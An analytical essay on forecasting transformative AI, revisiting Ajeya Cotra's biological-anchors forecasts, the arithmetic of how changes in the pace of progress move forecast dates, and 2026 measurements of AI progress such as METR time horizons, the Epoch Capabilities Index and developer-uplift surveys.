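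With the lower bar, Cotra's 2040 date also marks an event closer to the start of an intelligence explosion than her 2020 forecast did, though she still called the event transformative AI. She now thought the most likely route to it was AI that improves AI, which would set off an explosive feedback loop. Some readers doubted that the loop would be so strong. One argued that computing power, rather than human labour, already limited much of AI research, so replacing human researchers would speed it up less than she supposed.

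Cotra also lowered her estimate of the computing power needed because she now expected that a model could be trained on shorter tasks. She had thought that a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, as people do, and that it could learn to do this only from examples that each took hours. This had raised her median horizon to several hours. She had seen little evidence that developers could teach such quick learning without much computing power, but she now doubted that the first transformative models would need this ability. A model could speed up AI research by writing familiar kinds of code, and there was plenty of code to train it on.

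She therefore gave substantial weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of the brain, with a horizon of one second. Under the 2020 assumptions, cutting the horizon from 32 seconds to one lowers the requirement to about 2 × 10²⁹ and moves the date from 2035 to 2031.

A correction to hardware prices narrowed the gap in computing power by another order of magnitude. Cotra found that she had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which multiply to nearly ten. She did not change the rate of improvement, so the correction only meant that developers were further along than she had thought. At 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, that much progress would take nearly three years.

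Cotra also had reasons to expect faster progress. The 2020 report extended past trends in spending and research without accounting for what drove them. She now expected profitable AI products to attract more investment in chips and algorithms, and early AI systems to do some of the research, an idea that Tom Davidson was turning into a full model. Progress on several benchmarks had also been faster than forecasters predicted, though she was unsure how much weight to give this because she had not followed particular capabilities closely. As one reader pointed out, the record scores on two of those benchmarks came from applying massive computation to fairly simple techniques, so they may reflect spending more than the pace of new ideas.

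Deep learning had also kept improving with scale, though this changed neither the distance nor the pace. Cotra had already given an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would work with a large but not astronomical amount of computation. After two more years without a failure, she was modestly more confident that it would.

Some evidence pointed towards later dates, though she thought it weaker. Companies had been slow to turn language models into useful products, which suggested either that the models were less capable than they looked or that economic effects would take longer. The other evidence was a 2022 result known as Chinchilla, after the model trained in the study. Her report had assumed that the data a model needs grows as the 0.8 power of its size, so a model 1,000 times larger needs about 250 times as much. According to the Chinchilla result, it should get 1,000 times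 as much, which makes the required increase in computing power about four times larger.

Some readers disagreed with Cotra, arguing that Chinchilla could only bring AI nearer because it showed how to get better performance from the same computation, and developers could still use the old training method. If a forecaster fixes the level of performance needed, a better method reduces the computation required. Cotra had instead fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, so a method that uses more data for each parameter meant that her model needed more computation to train. I think the readers are right if the brain comparison is only a rough guide to performance, and few people would claim it is more than that.

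Readers also questioned the shape of the new forecast. It assigns a probability of almost 4% a year to transformative AI arriving between 2036 and 2040, then only 1% a year until 2050. If transformative AI had not arrived by 2040, someone using this forecast would give it just a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten years. Cotra replied that budgets were rising fast because they had started low. If tens of billions of dollars a year had not produced transformative AI by the 2040s, budgets could not keep multiplying, and each further year would add less probability. She admitted that she hadn't worked out the details. One reader answered that nobody can be sure the slowdown will begin right around 2040. Spreading its possible start over a range of years would make the drop in probability gentler.

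She acknowledged pressures on her own judgement. A large revision would make her earlier report look less reasonable, which gave her a motive to change too little. Most of her friends expected AI soon, and over two years she had heard far more criticism that her dates were too late than that they were too early.

### The argument in premises

Without the particular numbers, the argument has five premises:

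1. The human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second.
2. A model of roughly that size, trained by methods like those of 2020, could transform the economy.
3. Existing models show roughly how much training such a model would need.
4. Spending, hardware and algorithms will go on improving at about the forecast rates.
5. Somebody will train the model soon after it becomes affordable.

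People who reject the brain estimate usually suspect that the brain is so impressive that it must do more computation than anyone has noticed. Cotra replies that Carlsmith examined many places where this extra computation might occur, consulted experts and found most of the possibilities implausible. She still allowed for a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty. On her 2020 assumptions, an error of a factor of 100 would move the date by five to six years, which is significant but far too little to move it from 2040 to 2100.

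Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, disputed basing the estimate on the methods of 2020. He expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Cotra's model did include some chance that current methods would fail, but it couldn't easily represent a method that needed less computing power and that nobody had thought of yet. Astral Codex Ten judges that no such shift had happened by 2026, and that progress had stayed measurable on Cotra's scale. Yudkowsky also argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then. This argument holds up well because it gives a reason to expect an earlier date however the technology develops.

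Some critics of the training estimate thought the lifetime anchor was about right, since people learn so much from so little. Others thought training would take nearly as much computation as evolution's whole search. The dispute resembles one in psychology over how much of the mind is innate, and Filan asked whether that field could settle it. Cotra doubted it, because even if people learn nearly all their behaviour, most of evolution's search may have gone into finding a learning method that good, and developers would still have to find one themselves. She also kept the error bars wide because scaling laws, the measured relations between a model's size, its data and its performance, were very new in 2020 and came largely from language models. She considered horizon length the most important number after the brain estimate, but said nobody had directly studied it.

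That estimate requires 22 trillion data points, but a 2022 estimate put the public text available for training at only about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers can also use audio, video and private text, and they can make up for scarce data with extra computation, though this costs more.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's anchors mattered less than her assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, developers will eventually be able to afford almost any amount of computing required. But a forecaster still needs to estimate that amount to say when this will happen, and Cotra did assume that hardware progress would slow. nostalgebraist's brief criticism that her forecast for algorithms rested on very little research proved more damaging. According to Astral Codex Ten, the report's main error was assuming that algorithms would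 improve too slowly, and a rerun of Davidson's related model with measured rates gives 2030. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had warned that the model was overconfident because it treated such rates as single numbers instead of ranges.

A developer that can afford a training run also needs time to finish it. Filan pointed out that a computer performing 10²⁰ operations per second would need about 100,000 days, or nearly 300 years, to complete 10³⁰ operations. Cotra replied that developers can process many examples in parallel. If a model needs 100 million data points, they might process 100,000 at a time, in 1,000 successive steps. She thought this would probably work for short and medium horizons but was less sure about long ones, where each data point takes a long time. Her model also left out outside events that might halt AI research, so her dates assume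 that governments do not stop it.

A more general complaint is that biology is an odd basis for forecasting a technology when forecasters could extrapolate from AI's past progress. Cotra had trouble choosing a scale for that progress. She had heard some people measure it by the share of jobs that AI had automated and conclude that AGI was 1,000 years away. Others listed the senses and skills that AI had mastered and concluded that it was a couple of years away. The brain comparison at least gives people something they can try to measure, and it narrowed her own uncertainty to somewhere between 10 and 80 years.

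The brain argument hardly depends on the state of AI, which is a weakness of this approach. Cotra accepted that someone could have made much the same estimate in 1960. It would then have described the computing power a transformative model needed with 1960's algorithms, when the true figure should have been far higher. She made the range for model size wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would make little difference. This limits the problem, but the method still barely uses the information in the past few years' benchmarks.

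### Cotra's view in 2026

Cotra no longer seems to treat 2040 as her best guess. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she said that "top-human-expert-dominating AI" would probably arrive in the early 2030s. She limits the term to tasks a person can do remotely with a computer. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of the interview (2026), she expects perhaps a year or less between the automation of AI research and superintelligence beyond human control.

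In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. She gave a 5% chance to top-human-expert-dominating AI by the same date. She published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) in March, after a new model had already reached half the time horizon she had predicted for December. She kept the 10%, which some other forecasters had thought too high, and called full automation much more likely within the next three to five years than in 2026. She also said that for the first time she could find no solid trend that ruled out full automation in the near future.

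In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she gave better than even odds that AI would be self-sufficient within ten years, meaning that it could maintain and expand its own hardware if there were no people left. Lee's median estimate was 50 years.

None of these is a new median for transformative AI, so they can't simply replace the 2040 in Cotra's update. But AI that outperforms every expert at remote work is a higher bar than the one she adopted in 2022, which was automating most of AI research. If she expects AI to clear the higher bar in the early 2030s, her current views imply that 2040 is too late for the lower one. Anyone who cites 2040 as Cotra's forecast should therefore say that it dates from 2022.

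## Working out how far the date moves when the pace changes

Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra moved her median date ten years earlier, partly because she came to expect faster progress. How far a date should move depends on how much the pace has changed, how long the change lasts and how far off the event originally was. In the simplest case, you divide the remaining time by the factor by which the pace has changed.

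### An illustrative forecast of 2040

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster expects some event at the start of 2040, which is 13 years away at the pace of progress they have assumed. If the true pace is 1.5 times as fast, the same progress takes 13 ÷ 1.5 = 8.7 years, and the date moves to late 2035. The same calculation works for any date that rests on an assumed pace. The table gives other cases. The multipliers 1.5, 1.9 and 2.8 come from recent measurements of AI progress.

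| Pace from 2027, compared with the assumed pace | Years needed | New date |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 13.0 | Start of 2040 |
| 1.5 times | 8.7 | Late 2035 |
| 1.9 times | 6.8 | Late 2033 |
| 2.8 times | 4.6 | Mid-2031 |
| Rising 20% a year | 6.7 | Late 2033 |
| Doubling every year | 3.3 | Early 2030 |
| As assumed until 2030, then half | 23.0 | Start of 2050 |

A steadily rising pace needs a formula. Call the assumed pace 1, meaning one year of progress per year, and let it grow at a continuous rate g, so that after t years it is e^(gt). The progress made by time T is the area under that curve, which is (e^(gT) − 1)/g. The event happens when this equals the distance D, measured in years at the old pace. Solving for T gives

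T = ln(1 + gD) / g

If the pace rises 20% a year, g is ln 1.2, or about 0.182. With D = 13, T is ln(3.37)/0.182, or 6.7 years. If the pace doubles every year, g is ln 2, or about 0.693, and T is 3.3 years.

A pace that rises 20% a year leads to almost the same date as an immediate jump to 1.9 times the assumed pace. But in 2028, after one year of the gradual rise, the pace would be only 1.2 times what the forecaster assumed. A forecaster who measured it then and treated it as permanent would predict late 2037, four years too late. To forecast the date, the forecaster therefore needs to know both the current pace and whether it is still changing.

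The formula also works for a falling pace, where g is negative. If the pace falls 5% a year, the 13 years of progress take 21 years and the date moves to 2048. If it falls 10% a year, total progress never exceeds about nine and a half years' worth, so the event never arrives. For a distance of 13 years, the event arrives only if the pace falls by less than about 7.4% a year.

### Which dates move most

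The same change in pace moves a distant date by more years than a near one. Here are three forecasts made at the start of 2027, each for the start of the year given.

| Original date | Pace 1.5 times | Pace rising 20% a year | Pace doubling every year | Pace halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Start of 2029 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2028 | 2033 |
| 2040 | Late 2035 | Late 2033 | Early 2030 | 2053 |
| 2060 | Start of 2049 | Late 2037 | Mid-2031 | 2093 |

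A pace 1.5 times as fast removes a third of the waiting time, which brings the nearest date forward by one year and the furthest by 11. A pace that keeps rising brings distant dates forward even more, because it has longer to build up. If the pace doubles every year, forecasts of 2040 and 2060 move to within 15 months of each other. The date then depends far more on whether the pace keeps doubling than on how much progress is still needed.

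AI researchers' forecasts have shifted in much this way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares surveys from 2022 and 2023. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. In both cases the remaining time shrank by a little over a third, roughly as if the researchers had all decided that progress was 1.5 times as fast. They may not have reasoned that way, but the 48-year shift need not reflect a bigger change of mind than the 13-year shift.

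A lasting slowdown also moves a date further than an equal speed-up. Doubling the pace from 2027 brings a 2040 date forward by six and a half years, while halving it pushes the date back by 13. This is because a speed-up can bring the date forward by no more than the 13 years that remain, while a slowdown can delay it by any number of years. This doesn't hold for temporary changes. Two years at double the pace bring the date forward by two years, while two years at half the pace delay it by only one.

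These calculations compare the actual pace with the pace the forecast assumed, which may differ from last year's pace. Cotra's 2022 forecast already allowed for more investment and some help from AI in research, so dividing the time remaining in it by the full measured speed-up counts part of that speed-up twice.

The opposite mistake is to correct the pace but not the distance. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains why one piece of evidence can change both. If AI turns out to be more useful for AI research than expected, later milestones are probably closer, and progress towards them is also faster. Suppose the forecaster concludes from such a result that only 11 years of progress remain and that the pace is 1.5 times as fast. The new date is early 2034. Correcting only the pace would give late 2035, and correcting only the distance would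 give 2038.

### Correcting the 2020 forecast

Cotra's 2020 report offers a real case, because researchers have since measured the rates she had to assume. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. According to figures he takes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, it actually grew 10.7-fold. Computation alone accounted for 3.6-fold growth and better algorithms for another 3.0-fold. (The growth they expected is higher than the 2.3-fold a year that Cotra assumed after 2025, probably because it includes the steep rise in budgets she predicted before then.)

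We measure the pace of progress as the logarithm of the annual growth factor because the distance effective compute has to cover is in orders of magnitude. The expected growth of 3.6-fold a year is 0.56 orders of magnitude, and the actual growth of 10.7-fold is 1.03. Actual progress is therefore about 1.85 times as fast as expected, although the growth factor is about three times as large.

The largest error was in the rate of algorithmic improvement, which Cotra and Davidson put at about 30% a year, while the measured rate was 200%. This error accounts for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall in pace. Both were close on spending and on the price of computation, but they left out the growing length of training runs.

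Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress than the study she relied on had found, but this explains less than a third of her error. Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months implies growth of 1.7-fold a year, still far below threefold. Most of the error came from the task they measured. Astral Codex Ten cites later research in which the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Researchers have already found most of the available improvements on an easy task like matching the 2012 image classifier, but still have many left to find at the frontier.

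Cotra assumed that effective compute would rise nine orders of magnitude from 2025 to 2050, from 2 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10³⁶ operations. The table shows when it would reach her 2050 level if it instead grew steadily at the measured rates from 2025.

| Rates used from 2025 | Growth per year | Date of reaching the 2050 level |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 assumptions | 2.3-fold | 2050 |
| Measured rate for algorithms only | 5.2-fold | Mid-2037 |
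| Measured rate for computation only | 4.8-fold | Early 2038 |
| Both measured rates | 10.8-fold | Late 2033 |

Over this later period, computation matters almost as much as algorithms. Cotra was right that budgets would grow rapidly up to 2025, but she expected growth to slow sharply afterwards. If it slows that much, the date is closer to 2037 than to 2033.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress is disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tries to add up the gains from individual techniques. It cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues in which five techniques, including improvements to how a model splits text into tokens, together made training less than 1.5 times as efficient. The post allows roughly another factor of two for techniques the study left out. If algorithms improve twofold a year instead of threefold, effective compute reaches the 2050 level in mid-2035,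 about two years later than in the last row.

The corrected date of 2030 comes from a fuller calculation, John Crox's 2025 rerun of Davidson's model with Epoch's rates. The model adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which by itself moved the median from 2053 to 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten, correcting only the rate for algorithms would have brought the forecast very close.

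Crox also changed the amount of computation required for full automation. He estimated that the AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, this lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ operations to about 2 × 10³², assuming 2022 algorithms. By Crox's account, the model originally put full automation of the economy in 2040. The new rates of progress alone moved that date to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032. Together they moved it to late 2028 in his central calculation. His average was 2030 after he included slower and faster scenarios.

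In this rerun, changing the requirement moved the date further than changing the pace did, but the change to the requirement is less well supported. Epoch measured the rates, while Crox admitted that the 2.5% requirement was hard to ground in evidence. Someone who accepts only the measured rates should take 2034 from his work, not 2030.

Faster algorithmic progress also strengthens the objection that Cotra's brain comparison hardly depends on the state of AI. A reader raises this objection again in *Open Thread 422*, a later post by Alexander. Cotra's margin of about one order of magnitude either way roughly covered ten years of algorithmic progress at the rate she assumed, which is 1.2 orders of magnitude. If algorithms improve threefold a year, ten years of progress is 4.8 orders of magnitude, far outside that margin.

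The pace also greatly affects how long a later stretch of progress takes. Davidson estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them, according to Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Those four orders of magnitude take 11 years at the pace Cotra assumed after 2025, but just under four years at the measured pace. Davidson's median is three years because the pace in his model keeps rising as AI takes over more of the work.

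### From an uncertain pace to a range of dates

Each calculation so far has used a single value for the pace, but forecasters rarely know it that precisely. Suppose the forecaster with the 2040 date thinks there is an 80% chance that the true pace is between half and twice the one they assumed, and that it is as likely to be slower as faster. Half the pace gives 2053 and twice the pace gives mid-2033. The range for the date extends six and a half years before 2040 but 13 years after it, even though the uncertainty about the pace is the same in both directions.

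The table assumes that the logarithm of the pace follows a bell curve. The right-hand column also assumes that the distance is uncertain by the same factor of two, independently of the pace.

| | Only the pace is uncertain | Pace and distance are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | Mid-2033 | Late 2031 |
| Most likely single year | 2036 | 2034 |
| 50% chance by | 2040 | 2040 |
| 90% chance by | 2053 | 2061 |

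Greater uncertainty makes the most likely year earlier, while the median stays at 2040. Even the most likely year has only a 5% to 7% chance, so a forecast of that exact year would probably be wrong. Because of the long tail, if 2040 arrives without an intelligence explosion, the right-hand column's assumptions imply an even chance of one by late 2048, almost nine years later.

A tail this long appears only if the error in the pace persists. If the pace varied at random, with some years at half the assumed rate and others at one and a half times, the fast and slow years would mostly cancel out. After 13 years, total progress would typically be within about two years' worth of the forecast. Cotra's error did not cancel out because she had underestimated algorithmic progress every year.

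Her 2020 model left out this source of spread, as Hobbhahn had warned. Astral Codex Ten notes that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast common in 2026. If she had used a range for each rate, a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input and given more weight to early dates. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers routinely run such analyses on influential forecasting models and then compare the predictions with what happens.

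### Testing the shape of Cotra's 2022 forecast

In Cotra's 2022 forecast, the probability of the event arriving in a given year falls from 3.75 percentage points just before 2040 to 1 point afterwards, a drop that readers questioned at the time. Some fall is expected, since the event can only arrive in 2045 if it has not arrived already. But the yearly chance given that it has not yet arrived also falls, from about 6.4% to about 2.2%.

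Long tails alone don't produce a drop as large as the 73% in Cotra's forecast. The illustrative forecast with uncertain pace and distance also has a median of 2040, but its probability falls by about 40%, from 4.6 points a year between 2036 and 2040 to 2.7 points a year over the following decade.

Her defence, that budgets could not keep multiplying, explains only part of the drop. If the required amount of computation is equally likely to lie in any order of magnitude, the probability in each year is proportional to the pace. In her 2020 assumptions, a third of the pace came from spending and the rest from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Even if budgets had stopped growing in 2040, the yearly probability would have fallen only from 3.75 to 2.5 percentage points.

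A larger drop needs a further reason. Slower spending might also slow research on hardware and algorithms. Or the requirement might be less likely to lie in the next few orders of magnitude, because by 2040 developers would have tried the kinds of model that Cotra thought most promising. Both reasons are plausible and justify a substantial drop, but not one that happens entirely in 2040.

Suppose instead that the fall from 3.75 points to 1 is equally likely to come at any time between 2035 and 2045. The yearly probability then declines gradually, from 3.5 points in 2036 to 2.4 in 2040 and 1 in 2045. The chance by 2040 becomes 47%, the median moves to mid-2041, and the chance by 2050 is still 60%. The sudden drop in Cotra's forecast therefore makes little difference to her median, but it matters for the probability of a particular year in the 2040s.

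The early part of the forecast is odder. It gives a 10% chance by 2026, only 5 points more by 2030, and then 20 points more by 2036. None of her reasons for the update explains why the chance would grow more slowly in the late 2020s. She probably chose each percentage separately, as a round figure, rather than reading them all off one curve.

If slower spending lowers the yearly probability, the fall may come well before 2040. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calculates that if time horizons keep doubling every 170 days, AI will be able to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time in four years. The post projects that growth in computation will start slowing near the end of that period, but suggests that automation might begin to speed up AI research substantially at about the same time. The yearly probability around 2030 could therefore rise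 or fall, depending on which effect is stronger.

### The case for broad distributions

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues that people should spread their probability over a wide range of years instead of choosing between short and long timelines. He forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range is from three to 100 years away. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that his median was still 2038 and that he could not rule out such AI arriving within nine months.

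His main argument is that well-informed people still disagree. Anyone with a narrow range must think that most of these people are badly wrong, including specialists in fields that he or she knows little about. Yet when two equally well-informed people disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth about half the time.

Ord also points out that forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, is known for predicting early dates. In the forecast Ord cites, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, his most likely year is 2028 and his median is 2030. But he gives only a 27% chance of this happening by 2028, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord compares Kokotajlo's 2023 forecast for the automation of remote work with Cotra's and with that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder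 of Epoch AI who expects later dates. The three curves have similar shapes and overlap a good deal, although their medians are far apart.

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events, which makes a combined range wider than it should be. But Sarma and colleagues find that this doesn't explain all of the disagreement. People with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different dates, so Ord's argument holds.

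The arithmetic of pace and distance independently supports a broad range, though not one quite as broad as Ord's. A factor-of-two uncertainty in each produced an 80% range from late 2031 to 2061. To give Ord's range, each would have to be uncertain by a factor of about 2.7 toward earlier dates and 4.5 toward later ones. Cotra's pace was wrong by a factor of 1.85 within five years, and Crox's revision cut the requirement by almost four orders of magnitude. Errors large enough to give Ord's range are therefore believable, and his late tail also has to cover the chance that present methods stop working.

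Ord thinks a single year is a poor summary of such a wide range. Most people treat a named year as a deadline and will dismiss the forecaster when that year passes. He suggests telling the public that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. For planning, he splits Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

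Some readers accepted the broad range but thought that most people should plan for early dates. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have had time to prepare, so each person's work matters more, and it is easier to judge what will be useful because the world will have changed little. Ord agrees that governments should do more to prepare for an early arrival, but he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. He estimates that a new book needs about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has a one in five chance of arriving first. The book would keep about 80% of its expected value, so the risk of being too late is seldom enough by itself to rule out such a project.

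## Measuring the present pace

Forecasters need a number for the pace of AI progress to work out how far a date should move, but nobody can measure that progress directly. They instead time the tasks that AI can complete, combine its test scores into an index, or estimate how much it speeds up the people who build it. For Anthropic alone, estimates of this speed-up published in 2026 range from 1.1-fold to 12-fold, largely because they measure different things.

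### Time horizons

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, breaks the calculation into three steps. METR records how long human experts take over each task in a collection, estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. A curve of this shape links the two:

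chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those values make b about 0.58, and on that curve the model would be 90% reliable only on tasks of seven minutes or less. A forecaster therefore has to decide how much reliability an intelligence explosion requires. The horizon measures human working time, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes, though it fails half of such tasks.

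These are selected 50% horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and its later measurements.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

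The table's estimate for Opus 4.5 is half an hour longer than The Decoder's because METR had since changed its tasks, adding longer ones and removing flawed ones. In March 2026 METR also corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. A 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, so it hardly affects the trend.

Estimates of the trend itself vary more. METR first found that horizons doubled about every seven months, using models going back to 2019. *METR Time Horizons* gives this as growth of about 3.3-fold a year. It adds that METR already suspected the pace had been faster since 2024, but had only six data points for it. With the new tasks, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated about four months, or eightfold growth a year. The estimates cover different years, and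 the Institute's is for the 80% horizon.

The choice matters a good deal for a distant target. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will complete tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Reaching that level from the 16 hours that METR measured in March 2026 requires a 125-fold increase, or almost exactly seven doublings.

| Doubling time | Time for seven doublings | Date reached |
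|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 49 months | April 2030 |
| 4 months | 28 months | July 2028 |
| 89 days | 20 months | November 2027 |

Requiring 80% reliability would add two more doublings, since Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours. That would delay the date by six months at the fastest rate and 14 months at the slowest. *METR Time Horizons* also gives a reason to expect the doubling time to lengthen in 2026 or 2027. Part of the recent speed came from rapid growth in reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding success at tasks. Once this training uses a large share of the computing budget, it can't keep growing much faster than the budget.

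METR's tasks now limit what it can measure. When a model completes nearly all of them, its 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, and it fails too few to show where. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, so "at least 16 hours" is a lower bound. If the true value was 24 hours rather than 16, models would reach a horizon of one working year about four months sooner at the slowest rate of progress and less than two months sooner at the fastest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 update on public models, warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

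### From test tasks to real work

A time horizon describes tasks that a computer can usually score, but much real work is harder to score automatically. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject about half of the fixes by recent AI agents that passed the automated tests in a well-known coding benchmark. If the same were true at a model's 50% horizon, where it succeeds half the time, it would produce usable work only about a quarter of the time.

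Some AI companies have begun publishing records of how well AI performs their staff's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares these records with the benchmarks. At 80% reliability, AI completes tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The task lengths that other forecasters infer from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

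Some of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist in the same code may be up to ten times faster. If that accounts for a factor of ten, real work at OpenAI is still about three times harder for AI than the benchmark suggests.

If the real-work horizon stays 33 times shorter than the benchmark horizon, the forecast is delayed by about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, but the pace of progress is unchanged. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-work horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If so, the benchmark overstates the pace as well as the level. But OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give AI, and they probably attempt harder ones as the models improve. That would hold the success rate down, so four months of these records aren't enough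 to determine how fast AI is improving at real work. They do show that a one-year benchmark horizon would not mean that AI could do a researcher's work for a year.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test is uninformative when AIs score near zero or near 100%, so Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each AI together, which puts AIs on the same scale even if they never took the same tests. GPT-4 scores about 126 on this scale, GPT-5 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, 167.

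In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, some 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was roughly 16 points a year, which continues the faster trend without clearly exceeding it.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on this index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Eight points a year then means a doubling about every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year means one every four months. The first is close to the old doubling time, and the second is close to the estimates from the middle of 2026. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the rule comes from models that METR had already tested, and both measures rely heavily on programming.

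The speed-up may not extend much beyond such work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, but cautions that they mainly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because computers can check the answers. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The older pace has broader support than the newer one. METR's *Featured Research* describes a study of nine benchmarks, including robotics and self-driving, in which time horizons mostly grew at rates similar to METR's original seven-month doubling.

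A more basic problem affects every index. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning one on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Suppose a model's horizon goes from 4 hours to 8 and then to 16 in equal periods. Progress is steady if measured in doublings but speeds up if measured in hours. Similarly, if a point near the top of an index represents half as much improvement as a point lower down, a score that rises twice as fast there reflects no change of pace.

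Forecasters can't avoid this problem entirely, but they can reduce it by measuring both the distance and the pace on the same scale. The problem is worst when someone measures a speed-up on one scale and applies it to a distance on another, for example by halving the estimated time to an economic milestone because an index of test scores is rising twice as fast.

### How much AI speeds up its own developers

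Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. Researchers have estimated it by asking people, counting what they produce, and running controlled trials.

Surveys give the highest figures. In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 employees, whose median estimate, according to The Decoder, was that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by four. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold uplift would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast without AI, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers an uplift that large very unlikely. Employees who answer "four" may be thinking only of the tasks for which they use AI.

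Outside the company, METR (2026) asked technical workers separately about their speed and the value of their work, since people can do low-value work much faster without achieving much more. The 349 respondents gave median increases in value between 1.4-fold and twofold. METR calls such surveys "flawed but useful". The main flaw is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

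Code counts don't rely on anyone's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

Even so, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much code implies that Anthropic's researchers get more than twice as much done. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding. If every extra line of code required a matching amount of other work, even instant coding could only double both code and other work. Code has risen eightfold, so researchers must be able to use more code without doing proportionally more other work. In a standard economic model where coding continues to take half their time, total output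 rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code yields √8, or about 2.8, times as much output.

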